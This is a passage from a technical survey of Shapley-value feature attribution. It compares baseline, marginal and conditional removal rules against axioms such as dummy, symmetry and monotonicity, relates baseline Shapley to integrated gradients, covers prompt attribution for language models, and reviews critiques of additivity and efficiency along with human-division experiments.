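Shapley's theorem is about the game v, but people who read an attribution usually care about the model f. They expect, for example, that a feature the model ignores will get zero. Whether it does depends on the removal rule, which turns f into v. If a property of f carries over to v, Shapley's axioms extend it to the attributions. Otherwise, the attributions can satisfy every axiom for v and still look wrong for f. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly distinguishes attribution methods that take a model as input from those that take a masked function, which gives an output for each set of present features.

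### The axioms as properties of a model

Sundararajan and Najmi restate the four classical axioms as properties of f and add others from the economics of cost sharing. Below, x is the explicand and b is the baseline, if there is one.

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to f(x) minus a reference output, which is f(b) for baseline removal and the average prediction for the other two rules.
- Linearity: the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions.
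- Dummy: if changing feature i never changes f, whatever values the other features have, then i gets 0.
- Symmetry: if swapping the values of features i and j never changes f, and the two have equal values in x and in b, they get equal attributions.
- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's unit or zero point does not change any attribution.
- Demand monotonicity: if f never falls when feature i rises, then raising x_i does not lower the attribution of i.
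- Strong monotonicity for models: if f never falls when i rises, and f* rises at least as steeply in i everywhere, then the attribution of i is at least as large in magnitude for f* as for f.

Efficiency holds under all three removal rules, because it concerns only the game's values with all features present and with none. Scale invariance also holds under all three if the analyst converts the baseline or the data along with the feature. In the earlier example, recoding gender changed its attribution from 0 to −10 because the baseline stayed at zero, which stood for a man before the recoding and a woman after it.

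### An ignored feature that gets 11.25

Baseline and marginal removal satisfy the dummy property. Both run the model on inputs that mix the explicand's values with substitutes, and if the model's output doesn't depend on a feature, it makes no difference which value that feature has. Under conditional removal, a present feature also affects which substitutes the absent features get, so it can change the average output even when the model doesn't use it.

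Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model y² and a second feature, x, that the model ignores. The data contain three kinds of row:

| Probability | x | y | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| almost 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| almost 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The row being explained is (5, 5), which is rare. With neither feature known, the prediction is the average, about 2.5. Only one kind of row has x = 5, so knowing x is enough to predict 25. Knowing y, or both features, also gives 25. Whichever feature is added first contributes 22.5 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 11.25. These attributions satisfy all of Shapley's axioms because x isn't a dummy in the game.

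They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients with ten features. The model uses only three of them: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional removal still gave credit to the other seven, while baseline removal gave them zero.

Some of that credit comes from a shortage of data. To condition on a feature, their procedure keeps only the patients who share the explicand's exact value. If all ten of the explicand's values are unique, conditioning on any one feature leaves only that patient, and all ten features get equal credit. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. They also tried keeping patients with similar values, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations, but the attributions depended on the width, and they had no clear way to choose it. The experiment therefore confirms that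 the dummy property fails in practice, but it doesn't reliably measure how much the unused features reveal about the prediction.

### The claimed failure of linearity

Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional removal violates linearity. Their example adds a second model, which outputs x, to the model y². They explain y² with y as the only player, so y gets 22.5. They explain the second model with x as the only player, so y gets nothing. For the sum of the models, both features are players and each gets (30 − 3.5)/2 = 13.25. They conclude that linearity fails because y gets 13.25 instead of 22.5 + 0.

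The problem with this argument is that the set of players changes between the models. With both features as players throughout, the attributions add up:

| Model | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| y² | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| x | 2 | 2 |
| y² + x | 13.25 | 13.25 |

This is true in general because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the conditional game for two added models is the sum of their separate games. Sundararajan and Najmi also report large failures of linearity for a pair of small decision trees trained on the diabetes data. The cause is probably the same, because a tree of depth two can use at most three of the ten features.

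An analyst can therefore still explain a forest one tree at a time under conditional removal, but every feature of the forest has to be a player in every tree's game. Features that a tree doesn't use will then usually get some credit in that tree's explanation.

### Symmetry and monotonicity

The symmetry property can fail even under marginal removal. Merrick and Taly give a second version of their moving-company model, which recommends only applicants who are both male and good lifters. Swapping the two inputs doesn't change the model's output. In their data, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, marginal removal attributes 0.05 to sex and 0.45 to lifting.

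Treating each kind of applicant as a separate baseline shows why. If the baseline is a woman who doesn't lift well, the two features get 0.5 each. If it is a man who doesn't lift well, lifting gets all the credit. If it is another man who lifts well, there is no difference to explain. Weighting these results by 10%, 40% and 50% gives 0.05 for sex and 0.45 for lifting. Sex gets little credit because most applicants are men, so it rarely distinguishes this man from the others. This is a reasonable account of how he differs from the applicant pool, but it doesn't show that the model relies less on sex.

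Symmetry can fail even when the features are independent. Suppose the model is x + y, and each feature is either 1 or 2. If x equals 2 in 90% of the data and y equals 2 in 50%, the explicand (2, 2) gets 0.1 for x and 0.5 for y under both marginal and conditional removal. Symmetry is guaranteed only if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of the data unchanged.

Demand monotonicity holds under baseline and marginal removal, but it can fail under conditional removal. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model 100·x + y with three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the explicand changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1), the prediction rises by 1, but y's attribution under conditional removal falls from 16.1 to −7.9. The attribution is high at (1, 0) because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1 in these data, so knowing that y = 0 implies a high prediction. Under marginal removal, the same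 change raises y's attribution from −0.67 to 0.33.

Strong monotonicity for models holds only under baseline removal. In another of their examples, x and y are independent and x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. For an explicand with x = 2, the attribution to x is about 0.03 in the model √x + y. The model x + y is steeper in x everywhere, but the attribution to x is 0 because 2 is the average of x. This doesn't contradict Young's theorem, because a steeper model also changes the outputs for the substitute values, so the marginal contributions in the game needn't rise.

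| Property of the model | Baseline | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | yes | yes |
| Linearity | yes | yes | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | yes | yes |
| Dummy | yes | yes | no |
| Symmetry | yes | only for symmetric data | only for symmetric data |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | yes | no |
| Strong monotonicity for models | yes | no | no |

When features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same game, so conditional removal also satisfies the dummy property and demand monotonicity. The SHAP package's original algorithm for trees doesn't exactly fit any of the columns. When a feature is absent, it averages over the tree's branches, weighting each branch by how much training data followed it. Covert and colleagues find that these averages are not consistent with any distribution of the data.

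### Credit for information

The main defence of conditional removal is that a feature can be informative about a prediction even if the model doesn't use it. Under conditional removal, v(S) is the best squared-error estimate of the model's output for someone who knows only the features in S. A feature gets credit when learning its value changes that estimate.

Covert and colleagues strengthen this defence by proving that, for a given distribution of the data, conditional removal is the only rule whose outputs are consistent with the laws of probability. If the model also predicts the outcome as well as possible, v(S) describes the outcome itself, such as the probability of a disease given the features in S. They acknowledge that real models rarely predict this well.

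In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right removal rule depends on the application. They recommend marginal removal for explaining a particular model, and conditional removal for learning about the process that produced the data. In one of their examples, the model is x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3, the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the explicand is (1, 1, 1). Marginal removal gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3. If x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.5, conditional removal gives 1, 2.25 and 2.75.

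They also trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so it received no credit under marginal removal. When they included it as a player under conditional removal, it received credit and the other features became less important. An analyst who uses conditional removal therefore has to decide which unused features to include.

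Two further experiments compared the rules on practical tasks. In the first, Chen and colleagues predicted loan defaults with logistic regression, ranked each applicant's features by attribution, and replaced the top-ranked features with their averages. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This isn't strong evidence for the marginal rule, because in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average, which is what the test measures.

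The second, more informative experiment used real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The model was a lasso regression, which tends to select one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional removal found more of the 40 genes than marginal removal did, because it gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with the selected ones. But marginal removal did about as well when the model was an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while computing the conditional attributions took six hours.

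Credit for unused features can be useful or misleading when the concern is discrimination. Chen and colleagues point out that it can reveal a model's indirect dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although simpler correlation checks can too. But in the version of Merrick and Taly's model that hires only men, conditional removal gives sex and lifting equal credit, which hides that sex alone determines the decision. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement over such credit the indirect influence debate.

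Another advantage of conditional removal, which the table doesn't show, is that models that agree on the data get the same attributions. Suppose the company replaces the rule "hire if male" with "hire if male or a good lifter". Since every good lifter in the data is a man, the two models agree on every applicant. Conditional removal gives each feature 0.05 in both models. Marginal removal gives sex 0.10 and lifting 0 in the first model but gives each 0.05 in the second, because it also runs the models on women who lift well, and the data contain none. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* proves that, under conditional removal, if two models' outputs differ by at most some amount on the data, their attributions differ by at most twice that amount.

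No efficient rule can always combine this stability with the dummy property. If two features are exact copies, a model that uses only the first and a model that uses only the second agree on all the data, but the dummy property requires the rule to credit a different feature in each. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) proposes avoiding this choice by splitting the credit into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the dependence between features. This seems better than reporting conditional values alone because it shows the reader which features the model uses.

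### A uniqueness theorem for baseline Shapley values

Baseline removal has all seven properties in the table. For models with continuous features, the four classical axioms are not enough to determine whether any other method does too, even when the baseline is fixed. A game with n features contains only the model's 2ⁿ outputs for every mixture of explicand and baseline values, but a method with access to the whole model can also use outputs at intermediate values. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms when they can use these extra outputs.

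To narrow the choice of attribution methods, they turn to cost sharing. In a cost-sharing problem, each person i demands an amount x_i of some service, and f(x) is the cost of meeting all the demands. The baseline is zero demand, and the cost never falls when somebody demands more. Economists have two well-known ways of dividing the cost. The Shapley–Shubik method corresponds to Shapley values with baseline removal, and the Aumann–Shapley method corresponds to integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced for neural networks in 2017.

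In 1999, Friedman and Moulin proved that the Shapley–Shubik method is the only one that satisfies efficiency, linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance and demand monotonicity, given some technical conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi extend this result to models by converting any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems:

1. Shift each feature so that its baseline is 0, and reverse its sign if the explicand's value would otherwise be negative. By scale invariance, the attributions stay the same.
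2. Add a linear function that is steep enough to stop the model from falling in any feature. The original model is then the difference between two functions that never fall, and by linearity its attributions are the difference between theirs.

For example, take the model x1 − x2² with inputs between 0 and 1, the explicand (1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. Adding 2·x1 + 2·x2 gives 3·x1 + 2·x2 − x2², which never decreases when either feature increases. The attributions are 3 and 1 for this function and 2 and 2 for the added function. Subtracting gives 1 and −1 for the original model.

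The paper states the result for models without including efficiency, but the result does not hold without it, because doubling every attribution would preserve all the other properties.

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) identifies a more serious gap. Cost-sharing theorems consider only methods that never charge anyone a negative amount, but an attribution method has to allow negative numbers because a feature can lower a prediction. Such a method might also give negative attributions in the two cost-sharing problems, and then the theorem would not cover it.

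Path methods show how this can happen. A path method moves from the baseline to the explicand along some route and credits each feature with the change in output that occurs while that feature is changing. Take the model x1·x2 and a route from (0, 0) to (1, 1) that first goes all the way round the square:

| Step | Change in output |
|---|---|
| x1 rises to 1 | 0 |
| x2 rises to 1 | +1 |
| x1 falls to 0 | −1 |
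| x2 falls to 0 | 0 |
| x1 rises to 1 | 0 |
| x2 rises to 1 | +1 |

Feature x1 gets −1 and x2 gets 2, although raising x1 never lowers the output. The method still satisfies efficiency, linearity and dummy. It gives a weight of 2 to the ordering that adds x1 first and −1 to the ordering that adds x2 first. Weber's theorem on random-order values needs an extra condition to exclude such negative weights.

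Lundstrom and colleagues propose a similar condition for models, called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards the explicand's. Every attribution method that satisfies this condition along with efficiency, linearity and dummy is an average over paths from the baseline to the explicand on which no feature reverses direction.

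For baseline Shapley values, the gap looks easy to close by also requiring that a feature get zero attribution when its value in the explicand equals its baseline value. In a cost-sharing problem, demand monotonicity then prevents the feature's attribution from falling below zero as its value rises. Sundararajan and Najmi do not list this mild requirement, but their reduction seems to work with it.

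### What separates baseline Shapley from integrated gradients

Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the explicand and adds up the model's slope in each feature along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (b + α(x − b)) dα

The Shapley value with baseline removal is also a path method. It averages over n! paths from the baseline to the input being explained, one for each ordering of the n features, and each path changes one feature at a time.

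The two methods can give the same answer. In the worked example with the model 2·x1 + 4·x1·x2 + 6·x1·x2·x3, integrated gradients also gives 6, 4 and 2. For instance, the slope in x1 at (α, α, α) is 2 + 4α + 6α², which averages 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 along the line.

Shapley values with baseline removal and integrated gradients differ for the model (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5, 1) with a baseline of zeros. The prediction is 216, x1 alone gives 125 and x2 alone gives 1. With baseline removal, the Shapley value of x1 is the average of 125 and 216 − 1, which is 170, and x2 gets 46. The model's slopes in x1 and x2 are equal everywhere on the straight line from the baseline to the input, so integrated gradients divides the 216 in the ratio 5 to 1 and gives 180 and 36.

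Sundararajan and Najmi explain that Shapley values approach integrated gradients as we divide each feature's change into more and more equal steps and treat every step as a player. With one step per feature, x1 gets 170. With two steps it gets 175, with four it gets 177.5, and as the number of steps grows its total approaches 180, the integrated gradients attribution.

Proportionality is the axiom that favours integrated gradients here. It requires the attributions to be proportional to the explicand's values if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Sundararajan and Najmi claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies proportionality, linearity, dummy, scale invariance and symmetry, but their proof has the same gap as the one for baseline Shapley values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*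 (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repairs the result using linearity, scale invariance, efficiency, proportionality and non-decreasing positivity, without needing dummy or symmetry.

Demand monotonicity favours baseline Shapley values over integrated gradients, as the model min(x1, x2) with a baseline of zeros shows. For the explicand (0.5, 1), integrated gradients attributes all 0.5 of the output to x1, because x1 is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline. If x1 rises to 5, the output rises to 1, but x2 is now the smaller value and receives the full attribution. The attribution of x1 therefore falls from 0.5 to 0, although raising x1 never lowers the output. The baseline Shapley value of x1 rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

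Neither axiom seems compelling enough to settle the choice. Proportionality makes sense when the features are amounts of the same thing, such as spending in two shops, but few models depend only on the sum of such amounts. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) adds that an analyst who already knows the function needn't choose a method by its behaviour on all possible functions. It cites a result that the Aumann–Shapley method also satisfies the axioms of the Shapley–Shubik theorem when marginal costs are increasing. Marginal costs are increasing in the cubic model, so demand monotonicity gives no reason to prefer 170 and 46 to 180 and 36 there.

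Practical considerations may matter more. Integrated gradients needs a differentiable model, so it doesn't work for tree ensembles. For images with a black baseline, its intermediate inputs are darker copies of the original. Baseline removal instead produces images that mix black and original pixels, which Sundararajan and Najmi consider less realistic.

Both methods also depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use the model x1·x2 with the explicand (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 to x1 and 1 to x2, because only x2 differs from the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this flexibility as useful. A rejected loan applicant can't change her age, so a baseline with her own age keeps age out of the explanation. That baseline would also conceal any age discrimination, so a regulator would need a different one.

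### Several outputs and random outputs

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* proves that, for a model with several outputs, the classical axioms require separate Shapley values for each output. This result is also about games, so what it means for the model depends on the removal rule. Suppose the first output equals x1, the second equals x2, and the features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. For the explicand (1, 1), conditional removal gives x2 a credit of 0.25 for the first output, even though that output doesn't use x2, while marginal removal gives x2 a credit of 0.

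The paper presents its result as conditional on the axioms. A method can mix outputs if it gives up additivity, or if it requires efficiency only for a weighted combination of the outputs. For example, an analyst who wants to explain an overall health score could combine the outputs into that score and then explain it as a single prediction.

Large language models raise a different problem, because the same prompt can produce different answers. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) treats parts of a prompt as players. The value of a coalition is a number computed from the model's answer to only the parts in that coalition, such as its similarity to the answer for the full prompt.

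Efficiency fails if the analyst generates a new answer each time the formula needs a coalition's value. Suppose a prompt has two parts, where the empty prompt is worth 0, the second part alone is worth 0.5 and the full prompt is worth 1. The value of the first part alone appears once in each part's attribution, with opposite signs. If it comes out as 0.6 in the first part's attribution and 0.4 in the second's, both parts get 0.55, and the total is 1.1 instead of 1.

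Naudot and colleagues solve this by caching the first answer for each coalition and reusing it. The cached values form an ordinary game, so its Shapley values satisfy efficiency, symmetry and dummy. Without caching, symmetry and dummy hold only in a limited sense. For dummy, this means that a part of the prompt gets an attribution of zero if every measured effect of adding it happens to be zero.

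Caching makes the axioms hold for one set of stored answers, but it does not extend the dummy property to the model. If a sentence in the prompt does not affect the probabilities of the model's answers, the stored answers with and without it are still separate random draws. They will usually differ, so the sentence will get some credit by chance, and another run would produce a different game and different credit. It is better to estimate the game in which each coalition's value is its average over all possible answers, because an irrelevant sentence is a dummy in that game. Averaging several answers per coalition brings the estimates closer to that game's values but requires more calls to the model.

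Two methods in the paper that need less computation violate some of the axioms even when the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Leave-one-out, which removes one part at a time from the full prompt, satisfies symmetry and dummy but not efficiency. If an answer is worth 1 only when two parts are both present, each part gets 1, so the total is 2 instead of 1.

The other method, a sliding window, computes Shapley values within short runs of neighbouring parts, keeps everything outside the run present, and averages the results for each part. It satisfies dummy but neither efficiency nor symmetry. The paper's example has four parts, a to d, where {a, b} and {b, c} are worth 1, the full prompt is worth 2 and every other coalition is worth 0. With windows of two parts, the method as defined gives 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25 instead of 2. The paper's figures are smaller,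 apparently because they were computed without the parts outside each window, but its conclusion is still correct. Parts a and c are symmetric in this game, but they get different credit because a, as the first part of the prompt, belongs to only one window, while c belongs to two.

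## Whether fairness axioms suit explanations

The Shapley axioms were written for sharing a payoff fairly among people. A feature cannot be treated unfairly, so the axioms need a different justification when an analyst applies them to a model. The dummy axiom is easy to justify because an explanation that credits an unused feature can mislead. Symmetry is a reasonable default unless the analyst knows something about the order or causes of the features. Efficiency and additivity are harder to justify.

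### Additivity and a model that multiplies its inputs

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* quotes a 1994 textbook by the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms, symmetry and dummy. The paper objects that the sum of two games doesn't mean very much, so the axiom mainly serves to make the answer unique. It argues that Shapley values therefore suit additive models and provide little information about others.

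Its example is a model that multiplies its d features together. The features are independent and each has an average of 0, so marginal and conditional removal give the same game. Each absent feature contributes its average of 0 as a factor, so every coalition except the full set is worth 0. Every feature therefore gets f(x)/d, whatever its value.

For the model x1·x2·x3 and the explicand (1, 2, 10), the prediction is 20 and each feature is attributed 6.67. But raising x1 by one unit would add 20 to the prediction, while raising x2 would add 10 and raising x3 only 2, so the attributions don't help someone who wants to know which change would matter most. Equal attributions are less strange for percentage changes, since raising any of the three features by 10% adds 2.

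The result depends on the averages being 0. For x1·x2 with the explicand (2, 10), each feature gets 10 if both averages are 0. If both averages are 1, the coalitions are worth 1, 2, 10 and 20, and the attributions are 5.5 for x1 and 13.5 for x2.

The example is also a poor argument against additivity in particular. All the features are symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency already require equal shares. A rule that satisfies those two axioms but not additivity would give the same answer.

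The paper concedes that additivity seems necessary for saying anything meaningful about an additive model. Without it, an analyst could use the rule that splits the total equally among the non-dummy features. For the linear model x1 + 9·x2, with feature averages of 0 and the explicand (1, 1), this rule gives 5 to each feature, while the Shapley value gives 1 and 9.

This concession goes slightly too far. The broader dummy axiom says that a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount, which also gives 1 and 9. The proportional Shapley value satisfies this axiom but isn't additive.

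Ensembles provide a better argument for additivity. A boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many trees, so the sum of two games has a clear meaning. Under the proportional Shapley value, adding the term 2·x2 to the worked example cut x1's attribution from 12 to 7. If that term came from a separate tree, x1 would get 12 when the analyst explains the trees one at a time but 7 when she explains the ensemble as a whole, a conflict that additivity rules out.

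In a boosted classifier, the trees usually add up to the log-odds and not to the probability, so the argument from ensembles doesn't support additivity for explanations of the probability. The axiom also applies to sums that aren't part of how the model was built. For instance, x1·x2 = ½(x1 + x2)² − ½x1² − ½x2², so the attributions for those three terms must add up to the attributions for the product. An axiom limited to the actual parts of an ensemble would be easier to defend, but it might not single out one attribution rule.

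### Efficiency when features interact

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, object to the efficiency axiom because they see no reason why importance should add up when features interact. They study how much a feature matters for predicting an outcome across a whole population. They prefer LOCO ("leave out covariates"), which measures the increase in prediction error when the analyst drops a feature and predicts from the rest.

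LOCO and the Shapley value disagree in the earlier example of two independent inputs that are each −1 or 1. If the outcome is their product, the inputs together explain a variance of 1. Dropping either input loses all of it, so LOCO gives each input 1, for a total of 2, which shows that both are indispensable. The Shapley value divides the variance they explain together, so each input gets 1/2.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question why importance should depend on every smaller model, since most of these predict badly. They ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, when a LOCO value is simply an increase in error. This second objection seems overstated. They show that when prediction error measures a model's worth, the Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO values over the smaller models, which is meaningful, though harder to picture than one LOCO value.

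They propose three axioms of their own:

- Functional dependence: a feature's importance is 0 exactly when the expected outcome, given all the features, does not depend on it.
- Correlation-free: importance does not depend on how the feature is related to the other features.
- Linear agreement: if the expected outcome is a linear function of the features, a feature's importance is the square of its coefficient.

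Linear agreement is incompatible with efficiency. In the earlier regression example, 2·X1 + X2 with a correlation of 0.5, the predictors explain a variance of 7. The squared coefficients are 4 and 1, so neither predictor gets the remaining 2, which comes from their correlation. Squared coefficients also depend on units. Recording a height in centimetres instead of metres divides its importance by 10,000. Verdinelli and Wasserman acknowledge that linear agreement is debatable and say that their main argument doesn't need it.

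Shapley values violate functional dependence. In one of the paper's cases, all d features are identical and the outcome is γ times the sum of every feature except the first, plus noise. The first feature still gets a share, even though the outcome formula leaves it out. The paper gives this share as γ²d², which can't be right, because the features together explain only γ²(d − 1)². With ten features and γ = 1, the total is 81 and the first feature gets 8.1, so the objection still holds after the correction.

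A measure called decorrelated LOCO satisfies all three axioms. It is the value LOCO would have if the feature were independent of the others, divided by the feature's variance. But computing it requires predictions for combinations of values that may be rare in the data, where estimates are unreliable. Verdinelli and Wasserman instead recommend ordinary LOCO divided by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. This satisfies linear agreement but not, in general, the correlation-free axiom, so their axioms don't settle which measure to use in practice.

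In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) agree with this critique that efficiency can distort importance when features interact or are correlated, but they doubt that importance should always ignore correlation. For example, a house's floor area and number of rooms carry overlapping information about its price, so someone who wants to measure each feature's unique contribution may want to discount both.

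One proposal is a single minimal axiom: a feature has zero importance exactly when it provides no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. This is close to Feldman's exclusion axiom. It usually agrees with checking whether the expected outcome functionally depends on the feature, but the two differ if a feature affects only the outcome's spread. For example, if the outcome has mean X1 and variance X2, the expected outcome doesn't depend on X2, but X2 still provides information about the outcome.

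Shapley values fail the minimal axiom for the reason Feldman gave. The paper simulates two features with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depends only on the first. Shapley values still give the second feature some importance, which an exact calculation puts at 18% of the explained variance.

This does not count against efficiency, however, because Feldman's proportional rule gives the second feature zero attribution and is still efficient. It violates additivity instead.

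### Accounting for the whole prediction

The objections to efficiency are weaker for a single prediction than for feature importance across a population. Someone who asks why her credit score is 40 points below average is asking about a specific difference, and efficient attributions add up to that difference. If the lender lists only the three largest reasons, she can see how many points they leave out.

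Without efficiency, attributions can be individually correct but hard to use together. In the worked example, the prediction is 12 and the baseline output is 0. Removing x1 alone lowers the prediction by 12, removing x2 alone by 10, and removing x3 alone by 6. These effects add up to 28, so they can't be read as shares of the prediction.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* describes efficient attributions as an answer to the question "Why f(x) rather than the average prediction?" People do tend to explain events by contrast with something else that might have happened, but the average may not be a possible prediction. If a model outputs only 0 or 1 and averages 0.3, no applicant can get a prediction of 0.3. Baseline removal avoids this problem by comparing the input being explained with one specific input.

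The paper also argues that people select causes instead of dividing credit among them. It uses an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings only at certain temperatures and only if it has at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary.

The Shapley value gives 2/3 to the temperature and 1/6 to each mutation, so it ranks the temperature first. An explanation that gave the temperature all the credit would also add up to 1, so the conflict is with averaging over coalitions, not with efficiency.

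### Shapley residuals

A more serious problem with efficiency is that dividing an interaction among features can hide it. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an admissions model that scores applicants as g + d − 2·g·d and admits those who score above 0. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for women, and d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other. Both features average 0, and we can treat them as independent in this example.

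A woman who applies to the first department scores 0, so the model rejects her. A man who applied there would score 2 and be accepted. The average score is also 0, so her attributions must sum to 0. Each feature contributes 1 when it is added first and −1 when it is added second. These contributions average to 0, so both features get an attribution of 0, although the applicant's sex decided the outcome.

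Kumar and colleagues propose reporting each attribution with a Shapley residual, which measures how far the feature is from contributing a fixed amount. The residuals are all 0 if and only if the game is inessential, meaning that each player adds a fixed amount to any coalition it joins. Shapley values describe such a game completely.

Suppose a model has three independent features, each with an average of 0, and the input being explained is (1, 1, 1). Shapley values attribute 1 to each feature both for the model x1 + x2 + x3 and for the model x1 + 2·x2·x3, although in the second model x2 and x3 contribute only when both are present.

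The residual of x2 in the second model can be worked out by hand. Feature x1 adds 1 whichever other features are present, so only x2 and x3 matter here.

1. List every step in which a feature joins a coalition. Write down the marginal contribution if the feature that joins is x2, and 0 otherwise.
2. Add up the steps along each route from the empty coalition to the full one. The total is 0 if x2 joins first and 2 if x3 joins first. No game has these steps, because in a game both routes must have the same total.
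3. Find the game whose steps come closest, as measured by the sum of squared differences. It is worth 0.5 for x2 alone, −0.5 for x3 alone and 1 for both. The value for both is the Shapley value of x2.
4. Subtract the steps of this game from the list. The differences are the residual.

| Step | Contribution of x2 | Closest game | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 joins first | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| x3 joins x2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
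| x3 joins first | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| x2 joins x3 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The residual of x3 has the same numbers with opposite signs, so the two add up to 0 at every step. This means x2 and x3 interact with each other but not with x1. Kumar and colleagues summarise a residual in one number by dividing its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the length of the list of contributions. Here the ratio is 1/2.

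Under marginal removal, a large residual indicates that features interact in the model, but under conditional removal it can also come from correlation in the data. For example, the model x1 + 3·x2 has no interaction, but if the correlation between its features is α, conditional removal gives attributions of 1 + α and 3 − α at (1, 1), and both residuals have length 2α.

Residuals are useful as a warning, but they don't replace the attribution. A full residual has one entry for every step between coalitions, which is 5,120 entries for ten features, and its norm doesn't show which features interact. Calculating the residual exactly also requires the value of every coalition.

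### Whether people share the axioms

Another way to defend the axioms is to show that people divide credit as the axioms require. Lundberg and Lee (2017) tested this with two tasks for paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by people who understand the model.

Lundberg and Lee gave people two tasks and report that their answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. In the first, 30 people explained a sickness score of 2 for a patient with fever and cough. The score is 5 with only one of the symptoms and 0 with neither, so each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. In the second, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly. The profit in dollars equalled the highest of those three numbers, which gives the men Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0.

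This is fairly weak evidence for the axioms. The paper shows only the most common answer to each task. In the first task, an equal split and the Shapley value both give 1 and 1, so only the second task can distinguish them. The second task is about sharing money. Neither task tests additivity, which would require comparing answers across games.

Economists have run more detailed tests. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked 286 people with no stake in the result to divide money among three others in seven games. In one version the recipients had earned the money in a quiz, and in another they received it by chance. In a third they were imaginary musicians who could play as a duo or a trio. The table shows two of the musicians' games.

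| Earnings | Shapley value | Equal split | Average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians 1 and 2: $800; 1 and 3: $600; 2 and 3: $400; trio: $900 | $400, $300, $200 | $300 each | $374, $296, $231 |
| Musicians 1 and 2: $600; other pairs: $0; trio: $600 | $300, $300, $0 | $200 each | $248, $256, $95 |

The average choices fell close to the line between the equal split and the Shapley value, with a weight on the Shapley value of about 0.37 in the first two versions and 0.61 for the musicians. Symmetry held on average, and additivity mostly held. The dummy axiom clearly failed, as the third musician's $95 in the second game shows. The experiment couldn't test efficiency because participants had to hand out the whole amount.

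The support for additivity is weaker than it looks, because an equal split is also additive. Also, no player in these games could earn anything alone, whereas a single feature often changes a prediction by itself.

d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, removed this restriction. They ran two experiments, with 75 and 74 participants after excluding careless answers, about three people who earn gold in a video game. Symmetry again did well, with 87% of the relevant divisions obeying it. But only 11% of divisions gave nothing to a player who added nothing, and additivity also failed.

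To test additivity, d'Eon and Larson raised what each player could earn alone by the same amount and left everything else unchanged, including the group's total of 60. This is equivalent to adding a second game that is worth 0 to the full group and in which the players are interchangeable, so additivity and symmetry require the division to stay the same. The division stayed the same in 58% of comparisons, and most of those came from people who always split equally. Participants gave much more weight to what each player could earn alone than the Shapley value does, and in four of the games nobody chose the Shapley value.

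These results undermine the claim that the Shapley value is what people naturally consider fair, but they are weaker evidence about what makes a good explanation. People may give money to an unproductive player out of kindness or because they dislike inequality, and neither motive is a reason to credit a feature that the model ignores. One of d'Eon and Larson's participants mentioned that groups in such video games usually share their loot equally, whatever each member contributed.

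## How the symmetry axiom splits credit among duplicated features

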